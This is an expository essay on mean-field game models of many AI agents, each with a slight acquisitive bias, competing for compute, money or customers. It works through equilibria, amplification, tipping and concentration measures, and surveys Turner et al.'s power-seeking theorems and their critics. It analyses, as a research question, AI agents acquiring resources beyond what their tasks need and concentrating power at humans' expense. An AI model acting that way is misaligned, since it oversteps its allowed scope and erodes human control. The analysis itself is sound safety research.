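# Mean-field models of many learning agents competing for resources

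## What mean-field models are and what they are asked here

A mean-field model is a mathematical description of a very large population of interacting agents. It tracks one typical agent that faces the statistical distribution of all the others, rather than tracking every agent and interaction. The name comes from physics, where researchers use the same simplification for systems of many identical particles. Economists, engineers and mathematicians have since applied it to banks, stock traders, household savings and wireless networks. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs, as long as there are very many of them and no single one has much effect on the rest.

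AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could form such a population. A great many of them might compete for computing time, money or customers, each with a slight tendency to acquire more than its task needs, called here an acquisitive bias. No single agent would be much of a threat, but the question is whether power would still become concentrated. The biases could cancel out, add up to a somewhat larger total, or reinforce one another until a few agents hold most of the resources. No published study seems to have put an explicit bias of this kind into a mean-field model of AI agents and measured where the resources end up, so an answer has to come from models that each cover part of the question.

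### Power-seeking in a single agent

The best-known formal results on acquisitive AI concern a single optimal agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random draws between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can pick either of two resting places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. They proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, keeping more options open tends to be optimal. Across all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the choice with more options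 as favour the choice with fewer. The proof involves no other agents, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense.

Two philosophers think that such results predict less than they seem to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grants that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose an option that strictly enlarges what it can bring about, but notes that many options cannot be ranked by power. One path might let an agent rule out the outcome it likes least, while another lets it raise the odds of the outcome it likes best, and which path attracts more agents depends on how easy they are to please. Tarsney concludes that the results are informative when near-absolute power is within reach, but may reveal rather little about a world of many comparable powers, which is the kind of world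 a mean-field model describes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Counting reassigned rewards also doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. Thorstad adds that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that such a small fault would not be catastrophic. That seems right for one agent, but neither the theorem nor the objections address whether it holds for a million interacting agents.

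### How a mean-field game works

In a finite game with N agents, each agent has a state, such as the resources it holds, which changes with its choices and with chance. Each agent's costs depend on its own state and on everyone else's. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, but computing such an equilibrium is generally very hard. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) describes the two assumptions that make the problem manageable. Homogeneity means that all agents have the same costs and the same dynamics. Anonymity means that an agent responds only to the population distribution, which is the fraction of agents in each state. The notebook *Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2022) gives the example of an agent with two rivals, one of whom cheats. The agent responds the same way whichever rival it was.

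As the number of agents grows without limit, each agent's influence on the distribution shrinks to zero, but the distribution still strongly affects each agent. A mean-field game is a game in this limit.

In a one-shot example, each agent takes an amount x of a shared resource and receives the payoff x − x²/2 − kx̄x, where x̄ is the average amount taken and k measures how much crowding reduces the payoff. An agent that treats x̄ as fixed does best by taking 1 − kx̄. Since all agents are alike, the average equals what each one takes, so x̄ = 1/(1 + k). With k = 1/2, everyone takes 2/3. This is a mean-field equilibrium, meaning that the strategy is best given the population distribution and also produces that distribution.

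Mathematicians call the problem of finding one strategy for all the agents that maximizes their common benefit mean-field control. Under that strategy, each agent would take only 1/2. At equilibrium, agents with no acquisitive bias take a third more than is best for them as a group, so the effect of a bias has to be measured against what unbiased agents take.

When agents accumulate over time, a pair of differential equations does the same work. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, give them for states with any number of dimensions. With one dimension, the resources x that an agent holds, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation comes first and the Fokker–Planck equation below it:

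$$-\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}-\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+H\!\left(x,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)=F(x,m_t)$$

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t}-\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x^2}-\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\!\left[m\,H_p\!\left(x,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)\right]=0$$

The convention is to write costs instead of payoffs, so agents want u to be small. The symbols mean the following.

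- $u(t,x)$ is the value function: the lowest expected cost that an agent holding x at time t can achieve between then and the final time T.
- $m_t(x)$, or m for short, is the population distribution at time t, given as the density of agents that hold x.
- $F(x,m_t)$ is the running cost of holding x when the rest of the population looks like $m_t$. A further function $G(x,m_T)$ gives the cost at the end, so that $u(T,x)=G(x,m_T)$.
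- $H(x,p)$, the Hamiltonian, contains the agent's choice. If gathering at rate a costs $L(x,a)$, then $H(x,p)$ is the largest value of $-ap-L(x,a)$ over all rates a. Here p stands for $\partial u/\partial x$, the change in future cost that one more unit of resources brings.
- $H_p$ is the derivative of H with respect to p, and the best rate of gathering is $-H_p$.
- The terms with second derivatives come from random gains and losses that strike each agent separately.

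If effort costs a²/2, the best rate is $-\partial u/\partial x$, so an agent gathers in proportion to how much one more unit would reduce its future costs.

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is solved backward from the final cost G, with the whole future course of the population distribution held fixed, and gives the best response to that course. The Fokker–Planck equation is solved forward from the starting distribution $m_0$ and gives the distribution over time if all agents follow that response. Neither equation can be solved alone, since each contains the other's unknown. The obvious method is to guess a course for the distribution, compute the best response to it, compute the distribution that results, and repeat with the new distribution until the guess and the result agree.

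Laurière notes that this loop typically converges when each round shrinks the gap between different guesses, and that averaging over rounds can help when it does not. The shared-resource example shows both cases. With k = 1/2 and a starting guess of 0, the best responses are 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8, approaching 2/3. With k = 1, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever, though their average converges to the equilibrium of 1/2. The analyst calculates these responses, and agents that learn by trial and reward may or may not reach the same equilibrium.

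There can also be more than one equilibrium. Cardaliaguet and colleagues give a condition that guarantees uniqueness over any length of time, which in words is that agents dislike crowded states. The guarantee does not apply when agents gain from being where many others already are.

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field model is an approximation. It is usually justified by showing that if all N agents adopt the mean-field strategy, none can gain more than a small amount by deviating, and that this amount goes to zero as N grows. It is harder to prove that the finite game's own equilibria approach the mean-field one. *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (Carmona, 2020) gives an example with explicit formulas, in which N banks each borrow or lend in proportion to the gap between average reserves and their own. With finitely many banks, the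 formula for each bank's borrowing contains corrections of size 1/N, and the result depends on whether the banks fix their plans in advance or react to one another's current reserves. As N grows, the corrections vanish and the two results coincide. The approximation assumes that no agent stays large enough to sway the others and that agents do not act together, which is awkward when the concern is concentration.

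Two groups developed this theory independently. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, traces the name to papers that Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions wrote around 2005, and the treatment of one-shot games with a continuum of players to earlier work by Robert Aumann. Lasry and Lions (2007) wrote their survey, *Mean field games*, with economics and finance in mind, and considered many rational players who each see only aggregate information. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering, and wireless power control was one of the problems that motivated them. They split the task into a map from the distribution to the best response and a map from the response back to a distribution, then looked for a fixed point of the combined map.

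Economists had been doing something very similar without the name. They take prices and other aggregates as given, let everyone optimise, and check that markets clear. Carmona reads this as a search for a mean-field equilibrium. Cardaliaguet and colleagues draw the same link to the models of unequal households introduced by Aiyagari, Bewley, Huggett, and Krusell and Smith. The link is useful because economists have fitted such models to wealth data for decades, and nobody has comparable data on AI agents.

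### Three forms of slight bias

"A slight tendency to acquire" is too vague to put into an equation, but at least three versions of it are precise enough, and they behave differently.

The most literal version is a small bonus for holding resources. If the agent's task gives it a cost F(x, m), the bonus changes that cost to F(x, m) − bx, where b is a small positive number. Each unit held then lowers the agent's cost by b, regardless of how the unit is used. With b set to zero, the agent cares only about its task.

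Another version keeps the agent's rewards the same and changes its patience. The discount factor is the weight that an agent gives to a reward one period later. Because discounting compounds, a reward 100 periods away has a weight of about 0.13 when the discount factor is 0.98, and about 0.37 when it is 0.99. Patience is a different motive from greed, but a more patient agent consumes less now and keeps more, so it looks acquisitive from outside. The conjecture of Turner and colleagues about resource accumulation also concerns agents whose discount factor is close to one.

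The remaining version applies where agents compete for a fixed prize, such as a contract or a block reward in cryptocurrency mining. A biased agent values the prize slightly above its worth, say at 105 when it is worth 100, and spends accordingly. This bias has an effect only in a contest, where it can make agents use up resources instead of accumulating them, so an agent that is acquisitive in this sense can end up poorer.

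Each of these biases can be shared or unequal. Under a shared bias, every agent has the same b, the same raised discount factor or the same inflated valuation. The agents are then homogeneous, so a single population distribution is enough, and any inequality has to come from luck, different starting points or the way resources generate more resources. Under an unequal bias, some agents are more biased than others, and this difference can itself make some rich and others poor. Mean-field theory handles this case with several populations, as Laurière describes. Each population has its own cost function, and every agent responds to the distributions of all the populations. Huang and colleagues already allowed for a finite number of classes in fixed proportions. A million copies of one AI model, all with the same instructions, would be close to the shared case, but models from rival developers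 presumably would not.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Power can collect in more than one place. Take 100 AI agents that hold one unit each, in an economy of 1,000 units.

The agents might take a larger total. If each of 100 agents goes from holding 1 unit to holding 1.1, their total rises from 100 to 110, and their holdings remain equal.

Resources might instead concentrate among the agents. If one agent comes to hold 50 units while the other 99 share the remaining 50, the total is unchanged, but that agent has far more than any other.

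Or AI agents as a class might increase their share of all resources. If their joint holdings grow from 100 to 110 units while the economy stays at 1,000, their share rises from 10 to 11 per cent. If the economy also grows, to 1,100 units, the agents hold more but their share is still 10 per cent. Their share can also rise without any agent gaining anything, if people and firms lose resources.

Worries about human disempowerment are mostly about the class share, and perfect equality among the AI agents would not resolve them. Worries about one system getting out of control are about concentration. A mean-field game with a single population of AI agents can be used to study the total and the concentration, but it can be used to study the class share only if the modeller adds the rest of the economy, either as another population or as a pool that the agents draw down.

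### Measuring concentration

The total is a simple sum, but concentration needs a separate measure because an average does not measure it. Four agents that hold 1, 1, 1 and 7 units have the same average as four that hold 2.5 each.

The Gini coefficient is the most common measure of inequality. It is the average absolute difference in holdings over all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the mean holding. For holdings of 1, 1, 1 and 7, the average difference is 2.25 and the mean is 2.5, so the coefficient is 2.25/5 = 0.45. The coefficient is 0 when all holdings are equal. If one agent holds everything, it is 0.75 with four agents and approaches 1 as the population grows. Doubling everyone's holdings leaves it unchanged. Giving every agent one extra unit lowers it, in this example from 0.45 to 0.32, even though the total rises from 10 to 14.

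A top share is the fraction of all resources that the richest few agents hold. In the same example, the top quarter is a single agent, which holds 70 per cent. Top shares show whether inequality comes from a broad spread or from a few very rich agents, which the Gini coefficient can miss.

For very large populations, the shape of the upper tail matters most. In a Pareto tail, the fraction of agents that hold more than x is proportional to x^(−α). Doubling x leaves a quarter as many agents above it when α = 2 and half as many when α = 1, so a smaller exponent means more concentration. A light-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, thins out so much faster that no single agent holds a significant share of the total. The table gives values for an exponential distribution and for distributions that follow the Pareto formula over their whole range.

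| Distribution of resources | Gini coefficient | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (light-tailed) | 0.50 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.20 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.33 | 10% | 3.2% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 53% |

The exponential distribution and the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 have the same Gini coefficient, but the top 0.1 per cent of agents hold about twelve times as much in the Pareto case. The lower rows show that the top shares are also sensitive to α as it nears 1, with a fall from 1.5 to 1.1 tripling the share of the richest 1 per cent. Below 1, the largest holder keeps a noticeable share of the total however many agents there are, so the premise that no single agent matters no longer holds.

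## When every agent has the same slight bias

Suppose that every agent in the shared-resource game values each unit slightly more than its task warrants, by the same small number b. With x̄ again the average amount taken and k the strength of crowding, the payoff becomes

$$(1+b)x-\frac{x^2}{2}-k\bar{x}x$$

Each agent's best response is now 1 + b − kx̄, so the equilibrium average rises from 1/(1 + k) to (1 + b)/(1 + k).

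When k is positive, the agents are rivals, and each takes less if the others take more. When k is negative, they reinforce one another because a unit is worth more to an agent if the others hold a lot, as with telephones. The table shows what a bias of 0.02 does in four cases.

| k | Average with no bias | Average with b = 0.02 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rivals) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
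| −0.5 (reinforcement) | 2.00 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| −0.9 (strong reinforcement) | 10.00 | 10.20 | 0.20 |

If the other agents never reacted, a bias of 0.02 would make an agent take 0.02 more, whatever k is. Rivalry with k = 1 halves this increase, because everyone else also takes more and makes the resource less attractive. Reinforcement with k = −0.9 multiplies it by ten. Every agent first takes 0.02 more, the higher average makes it worth taking another 0.018, then another 0.0162, and these steps add up to 0.2. At k = −1 the steps stop shrinking, so the game has no equilibrium unless something else, such as a cap, limits how much agents can take.

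The bias increases the total by 2 per cent in every row of the table, because reinforcement also raises what unbiased agents take, from 1 to 10. The factor of ten therefore makes the bias seem more serious than it is. All agents in a given row take the same amount, so the Gini coefficient is zero with or without the bias.

### From one agent to a population

Most agents of interest accumulate resources over time and have both good and bad luck. In economics, comparative statics is the study of how an outcome changes with a parameter, and several of its theorems apply to mean-field equilibria. These theorems all start from a single agent that faces a fixed population.

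A bias toward acquiring resources changes both what an agent does at a given level of holdings and which levels it reaches. An agent that already holds a lot might slow down, so a more acquisitive agent may not end up with more. Light (2020), in *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes*, gives conditions that rule this out. The best action must rise with the bias and with the agent's current holdings, and higher holdings and higher actions must both make high holdings more likely in the next period. The agent's expected action is then at least as high in every later period as it would have been without the bias. Light also shows that, under standard conditions, a higher discount factor raises the best action, so patience works in the same direction as a bonus for holding resources.

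The case where all agents do this is harder because the population no longer stays fixed. The outcome then depends on whether the agents are rivals.

### Agents that compete

In the main example in Light and Weintraub's *Mean Field Equilibrium* (2020), competing firms each sell all they can produce, at a price that falls as the industry's average production capacity rises. Each period, a firm loses part of its capacity and can invest to add more, and the result is multiplied by a random factor.

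The theorem's main assumptions are that a firm with more capacity now tends to have more in the next period, and that a firm's capacity is less likely to rise when the other firms have more. The theorem also requires that each firm has a single best strategy and that its starting point stops mattering in the long run. Random events must affect each firm independently, so the theorem does not cover common shocks, which hit all firms at once.

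Under these conditions there is at most one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and average capacity was higher in one of them. Firms there would face stiffer competition, invest less and have less capacity in the long run. But then the average would be lower there, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning gives the direction of change. If average capacity fell when all firms became slightly more acquisitive, each firm would have two reasons to build more, its own bias and the weaker competition, so the average cannot fall. Light and Weintraub show that average capacity rises or stays the same when investment gets cheaper, when each unit of capacity becomes more profitable, or when firms become more patient. A bonus of b for each unit held has the same effect as higher profit per unit, so the theorem covers two of the three forms of slight bias, the bonus and the raised discount factor,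 but not an inflated valuation of a fixed prize.

Household saving only sometimes fits this pattern. When households save more in total, the interest rate falls and wages rise, and these changes can affect an individual household's saving in opposite directions. Light and Weintraub's uniqueness result applies where households save less when total savings are higher. They confirm this for cases where households are not too averse to risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at most one) and firms can easily substitute capital for labour (an elasticity of at least one). They expect weaker conditions to be enough.

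### Agents that reinforce one another

Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, study the opposite case, in which a higher state is worth more to an agent when the other agents' states are high. One of their examples is a network of computers, where securing one machine is more worthwhile if the others are secure, because an insecure neighbour can infect even a secured machine.

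The proof uses the map from a guessed distribution to the distribution that results when agents respond optimally to that guess. Under the assumptions, a higher guess leads to higher actions and a higher resulting distribution. Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an increasing map of this kind leaves at least one distribution unchanged, and any such distribution is an equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, and those in which agents with higher states take higher actions include a smallest and a largest.

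A parameter that makes high states more attractive raises the result of every guess, so the smallest and largest equilibria both rise or stay the same. Adlakha and Johari give the example of a rebate proportional to each computer's security level. A small bonus for holding resources has the same mathematical form.

### Agents that respond to a single number

In many models, agents care about only one feature of the population, such as a price or an average. *Robust Comparative Statics in Large Dynamic Economies* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2015) gives general results for such models, covering both households that save against bad luck and firms that enter and leave an industry. The results apply to changes in preferences and in the random process behind each agent's luck.

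Light (2026), in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions*, proves a related result. Let R(m) be the population's long-run average if every agent expects the average to be m. An equilibrium is a value of m for which R(m) = m, which is where the graph of R crosses the diagonal. A shared bias raises the curve. If the curve is continuous, the lowest and highest equilibria then both rise or stay the same. The result does not require agents to be rivals or to reinforce one another, and it allows any number of equilibria.

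The average has a lowest and a highest possible value, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. To the left of the old lowest crossing, the old curve lies above the diagonal and the lifted curve lies higher still, so the lowest crossing cannot move left. At the old highest crossing, the lifted curve is on or above the diagonal and must meet it there or further right, so the highest crossing cannot move left either. Crossings in between can move left, because lifting the curve has that effect wherever it crosses the diagonal from below.

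The same graph gives bounds on the size of the change. Suppose the bias lifts the curve by 0.02 at the old equilibrium, so the average would rise by 0.02 if agents did not react to one another. If the curve slopes down, as it does for rivals, the new equilibrium lies further along a falling curve, so the average rises by at most 0.02. If the curve slopes up and the equilibrium is the lowest or the highest one, the average rises by at least 0.02. Damping and amplification are therefore not limited to the linear example. For a very small bias, the increase is roughly the lift divided by one minus the slope. The slope in the linear example is −k, so k = −0.9 gives an increase of 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

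### How large the change can be

The theorems give neither the lift nor the slope, so finding them requires solving a particular model. Huang and Ma (2019), in *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games*, solve one in which each agent has a risk level between 0 and 1. The risk level rises at random until the agent makes an effort, which carries a fixed penalty, to reset it to zero. A given level of risk does more harm when the population's average risk is high. The preference that changes is reluctance to make an effort rather than greed, but it also changes slightly in all agents at once.

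With an effort cost of 0.5, agents reset their risk when it reaches 0.485, and the average risk is 0.346. Huang and Ma calculate that the average rises at a rate of 0.336 per unit of cost, so a 1 per cent increase in the cost raises the average by about 0.5 per cent.

In this model, an agent's choice depends only on the effort cost divided by the sum of 0.2 and the average risk. If the average that agents respond to had stayed fixed, the increase would have been about 0.7 per cent. The feedback removes nearly a third of that increase, because agents reset sooner when the population is riskier. A slight change in preferences therefore has only a small effect in this model.

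A simulation by Adlakha and Johari of computers with security levels from 0 to 50 confirms that the equilibrium moves in the predicted direction when the cost of effort changes, but it is not evidence that a slight change in what agents want has a large effect. They remark that even small changes in the cost can shift the equilibrium a lot, but the three costs they compare are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05 per unit, so the smallest step is a doubling and the highest cost is ten times the lowest. These costs are small only in comparison with the loss from a security breach, which the model sets to 1, and an agent can buy up to 25 units of effort per period. That much effort costs 0.125 at the lowest cost and 1.25, more than a breach, at the highest.

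In another simulation by Adlakha and Johari, each computer's security level depends on its agent's effort but also moves up or down one step at random. When they change the probabilities from 0.4 each way to 0.45 for a step down and 0.35 for a step up, the population shifts strongly towards low security levels.

The effect of a slight bias is easiest to see in agents that make no effort. If they are equally likely to move up or down a level, they end up evenly spread over the levels from 0 to 50, with an average of 25. If they move down with probability 0.45 and up with probability 0.35, each level has only seven-ninths as many agents as the level below it, and the average falls to 3.5. Swapping the two probabilities gives an average of 46.5. The drift is only a tenth of a step per period, but nothing pulls the agents back towards the middle, so it accumulates until they reach one end of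 the range.

In Light and Weintraub's model, decay limits how much capacity firms accumulate. If a tenth of a firm's capacity decays each period and luck averages out, adding an extra 0.01 units per period raises capacity by only 0.1 units in the long run. Limits on accumulation can therefore matter at least as much as the interaction between agents. Without decay or some other limit, a slight tendency to accumulate can have a large effect on the total even if the agents ignore one another.

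### When a small bias tips the population

Interaction can still turn a small bias into a large change if there is more than one equilibrium. Suppose an agent holding x receives a payoff of (1 + b)x − x²/2, plus 2x if the average holding is at least 1.05. The extra 2x might come from a market that opens only once agents hold enough to trade. An agent does best by holding 1 + b if the market is closed and 3 + b if it is open.

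With no bias, there are two equilibria. If all agents hold 1, the market stays closed and holding 1 is best. If all hold 3, the market is open and holding 3 is best. A bias of 0.04 changes these amounts to 1.04 and 3.04. But at a bias of 0.05, agents that expect a closed market hold 1.05 each, which opens it. The low equilibrium disappears, leaving only the one in which every agent holds 3.05. If the agents start in the low equilibrium, raising the bias from 0.04 to 0.05 nearly triples the total they hold.

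This happens only because the population was already close to the threshold. If the market opened at an average of 2, any bias below 1 would leave the low equilibrium in place. So a slight bias can tip a population, but whether it does depends on how close the population starts to the threshold, which may be hard to observe in advance.

The equilibrium a population reaches also depends on its history. Adlakha and Johari study agents that repeatedly observe the current population and respond as if it would never change. The population climbs to the smallest equilibrium if everyone starts at the lowest possible state, and falls to the largest if everyone starts at the highest. In the market example, a population that starts with nothing settles at 1.04 while the bias is 0.04 and moves up to 3.05 once the bias reaches 0.05. Removing the bias afterwards would not bring the population back down,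 because holding 3 is still best when everyone else holds 3.

The uniqueness condition that agents dislike crowded states excludes this kind of tipping. Lasry and Lions gave it a precise form. With F(x, m) again the running cost, their monotonicity condition requires that for any two distributions m and m′

$$\int \bigl(F(x,m)-F(x,m')\bigr)\,d(m-m')(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

The integral compares the change in costs at each level of holdings with the change in the number of agents there. It is positive when costs tend to rise most at the levels that gain agents.

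Suppose that two equilibria, m and m′, start from the same distribution. The agents in m could have behaved like those in m′, but this would not have lowered their costs, since they are already doing their best. The same holds for the agents in m′. Adding these two inequalities cancels the costs of effort, as long as they do not depend on the population, and shows that the integral, added up over time, is at most zero. If the condition holds strictly, so that the integral is positive whenever two distributions differ, then m and m′ must be the same.

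In the linear example, the crowding cost is kx̄x, and the integral equals k times the square of the difference between the two averages. The condition therefore holds when agents are rivals (k > 0) and fails when they reinforce one another (k < 0). In the market example, comparing the equilibrium at 3 with the one at 1 gives −2 × (3 − 1) = −4, so the condition fails again. A game that violates the condition can have several equilibria, but it may have only one, as the linear game does when k = −0.9.

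The argument relies on both populations starting from the same distribution. A long-run equilibrium has no fixed starting point, so a different argument is useful there, such as Light and Weintraub's for competing firms. Both arguments rule out a second equilibrium that a small bias could tip the population into.

### Who ends up holding the resources

In the linear and market examples, all agents hold the same amount. Once luck is involved, identical agents hold different amounts, and the theorems do not establish whether a shared bias would make these differences larger or smaller.

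Light and Weintraub rank equilibria by a single number, such as average capacity. The four agents in the earlier example hold 1, 1, 1 and 7 units, so their average is 2.5 and their Gini coefficient is 0.45. If their holdings change to 3, 3, 3 and 3, the average rises to 3 and the Gini coefficient falls to 0. If they change to 0, 0, 0 and 12, the average also rises to 3, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.75. A theorem about the average therefore doesn't show whether holdings become more or less equal.

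Adlakha and Johari's result for reinforcing agents is stronger. It implies that the fraction of agents holding more than any given amount does not fall. This rules out both of the changes above, because the first leaves no agent with more than 3 and the second reduces three agents to nothing. But every agent could still gain one unit, which would lower the Gini coefficient, or the richest agent alone could gain seven, which would raise it to 0.57.

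Light and Weintraub also extend their results to populations with a finite number of types. If only one type becomes more acquisitive, the average still does not fall. The other types face stiffer competition and invest less at any given capacity, so part of the biased type's gain can come from their losses. The theorem does not determine how far apart unequally biased types end up.

Both theorems about direction also assume that holdings have a fixed upper limit, which restricts these results further. In the capacity model, Light and Weintraub guarantee this limit by assuming that decay outweighs even the best possible luck, so that a firm that adds nothing always shrinks. This rules out a firm that keeps growing in proportion to its size through a run of good luck, as well as a true Pareto tail, in which an agent's holdings have no limit. With a fixed limit and a very large population,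 no agent can hold a noticeable share of the total, however biased the agents are. The theorems therefore assume that no agent becomes dominant, which is part of what one would want them to prove.

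## Agents that grow dominant or act together

Mean-field models assume that each agent is small and that the agents' luck is independent, so it averages out over the population. Both assumptions could fail for AI agents, because one agent might outgrow the rest and thousands of copies of the same model might make the same move at once.

### When many agents are not enough

Economists encountered the problem of size when studying industries with a few giant firms and many small ones. In a common model of such an industry, each firm has a quality level that rises with investment and falls through bad luck, and its profit depends on the levels of all the firms. A full strategy prescribes a response to every possible combination of competitors' levels. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) point out that storing such a strategy for 20 firms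 with 40 possible levels would take more than 20 million gigabytes. They propose that each firm consider only its own level and the long-run average state of the industry. The result, which they call an oblivious equilibrium, is a mean-field equilibrium for a finite number of firms.

A firm in such an equilibrium might still gain by watching its competitors. Weintraub and colleagues explain that a large number of firms is not enough to make this gain vanish. Their example is Microsoft's dominance in software. A strategy that ignored such a firm would perform poorly even if there were many others.

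What they require is a light-tail condition, which weighs how rare large firms are against how much they matter. Let g(x) be the largest proportional effect on any firm's profit of a small change in the fraction of firms at level x. This effect is typically greater at higher levels. Let X be the level of a firm picked at random in equilibrium. For every small number ε there must be a level z such that, in markets of every size,

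$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}_{\{X>z\}}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{\{X>z\}}$ equals 1 if the firm is above level z and 0 otherwise. In words, firms above some level must be so rare that their expected effect on everyone else is negligible. Weintraub and colleagues prove that, under this condition and some technical assumptions, the gain from watching competitors goes to zero as the market grows.

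In the worked example, consumers choose among products of different quality, and g(x) is proportional to x^θ, where θ measures how much consumers care about quality. If θ is below 1, the condition holds as long as average quality stays bounded as the market grows. Log-normal distributions, which can be quite unequal, meet this requirement. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 does not, because its average is infinite. An exponent of 1.1 is enough, even though the richest 1 per cent of agents then hold about two-thirds of the total. So the condition excludes a single dominant agent in a very large population, but it allows a small fraction of agents to hold most of the resources.

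The number of firms needed for the approximation to work depends on the industry. Weintraub and colleagues mention one computed example in which it worked well even though the four largest firms had almost the whole market, and another in which it failed until there were over a thousand firms.

A model with infinitely many agents can also have an equilibrium that violates the condition. In *Industry dynamics*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2011) construct one that does not describe large finite markets. They also cite the economist Xavier Gabaix's estimate that the movements of the 100 largest US firms appear to explain a third of the variation in US output.

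A single large agent can make the total resources fluctuate much more, even when there are many agents. If one of 10,000 agents holds 20 per cent of the resources, the others hold equal shares, and each agent's holdings rise or fall by an independent random percentage, the total fluctuates as much as it would with only 25 equal agents, because nothing offsets the large agent's random gains and losses.

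### Returns that shrink or grow with size

The light-tail condition concerns the equilibrium, so a modeller has to solve the model to check it. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) gives conditions that a modeller can check before solving the model, and which allow holdings to have no upper limit.

The central requirement is a form of decreasing returns. The gain in payoff from a higher level must shrink to zero as an agent grows. A large agent that maximizes only its immediate payoff must also tend to shrink, for instance because its assets wear out. Under these conditions, a large agent has almost nothing to gain from growing further, so it stops investing for the future and drifts back down. With some technical conditions, at least one equilibrium exists, every equilibrium is light-tailed, so no agent becomes dominant, and each equilibrium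 is a good approximation to the game with a large but finite number of agents.

Adlakha and colleagues apply the theorem to three kinds of industry, beginning with investment in quality. A firm at level x that invests a receives

$$\frac{c\,(x+1)^{\theta}}{\sum_y f(y)(y+1)^{\theta}}-da$$

where f(y) is the fraction of firms at level y, c is a constant and d is the price of a unit of investment. The investment succeeds with probability αa/(1 + αa), which moves the firm up one level, and the firm loses a level through depreciation with probability δ.

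The result depends on θ. With θ = 0.5, moving up one level from the bottom adds 0.41 to the firm's term in the numerator, but moving up one level from level 99 adds only 0.05. With θ = 1.5, the same two steps add 1.8 and 15. The theorem applies whenever θ is below 1. At 1 or above, the reward for another level never shrinks while its cost stays the same, so a firm may keep investing however large it is. The population may then never settle down, and if so, no long-run equilibrium exists.

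In the version with spillovers, firms also learn from those ahead of them, for example by imitating their research. This works like extra investment of up to γS, where S is the largest possible spillover and γ its strength. The theorem now also requires

$$\gamma<\frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)\,\alpha S}$$

With α = S = 1 and a depreciation rate of 0.1, γ must be below 0.11. Above that value, a firm that invests nothing can still grow if enough others are ahead of it, so the firms could keep driving one another's growth without limit. Adlakha and colleagues think it plausible that a few firms would then invest heavily and become dominant while many small ones rely on the spillovers, but they describe this only informally.

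The remaining example is learning by doing, in which a firm's costs fall as it gains experience from production, and experience fades over time. Let s* be the most profitable output for a firm with unlimited experience at the highest possible price. The theorem requires that very experienced firms forget faster than they learn at any output up to s*. Suppose a firm that produces s gains a level of experience with probability 0.01s/(1 + 0.01s) and loses one with probability 0.1. The two probabilities are equal at an output of about 11, so the condition holds if s* is 10 but fails if it is 12. If costs rise with the square of output, valuing each sale at a fifth more than its price would raise a firm's most profitable output from 10 to 12. That is more than a slight bias, but a smaller one would be enough in an industry where s* was already closer to 11.

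Adlakha and colleagues prove that decreasing returns are enough to prevent dominance. They expect but do not prove that increasing returns produce concentrated markets. This expectation fits what economists observe in industries where learning by doing is strong.

### What a small bonus does to the theorem

A bonus b for each unit held violates the requirement of decreasing returns no matter how small b is, because a firm at level one million still gains b from the next level. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it does not determine what happens, but the quality model is simple enough to work out.

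For a very large firm with θ below 1, another level adds almost nothing to profit. It brings only the bonus in each later period, which is worth b/(1 − β) in total if β is the discount factor. The firm therefore chooses the investment a that maximizes

$$-da+\frac{\beta b}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha a}{1+\alpha a}$$

If it invests at all, its best choice satisfies (1 + αa)² = αβb/((1 − β)d). The firm grows on average if its chance of success exceeds δ, and this happens when

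$$b>\frac{(1-\beta)\,d}{\alpha\beta(1-\delta)^2}$$

With α = d = 1 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.065 for a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.012 for a discount factor of 0.99. Large firms still shrink if the bonus is below the threshold, and the upper tail barely changes. Above the threshold, firms grow forever and no long-run equilibrium exists. Patience and the wish for more therefore reinforce each other, and when agents are very patient, a bonus of little more than 1 per cent of the price of investment is enough to cause this endless growth.

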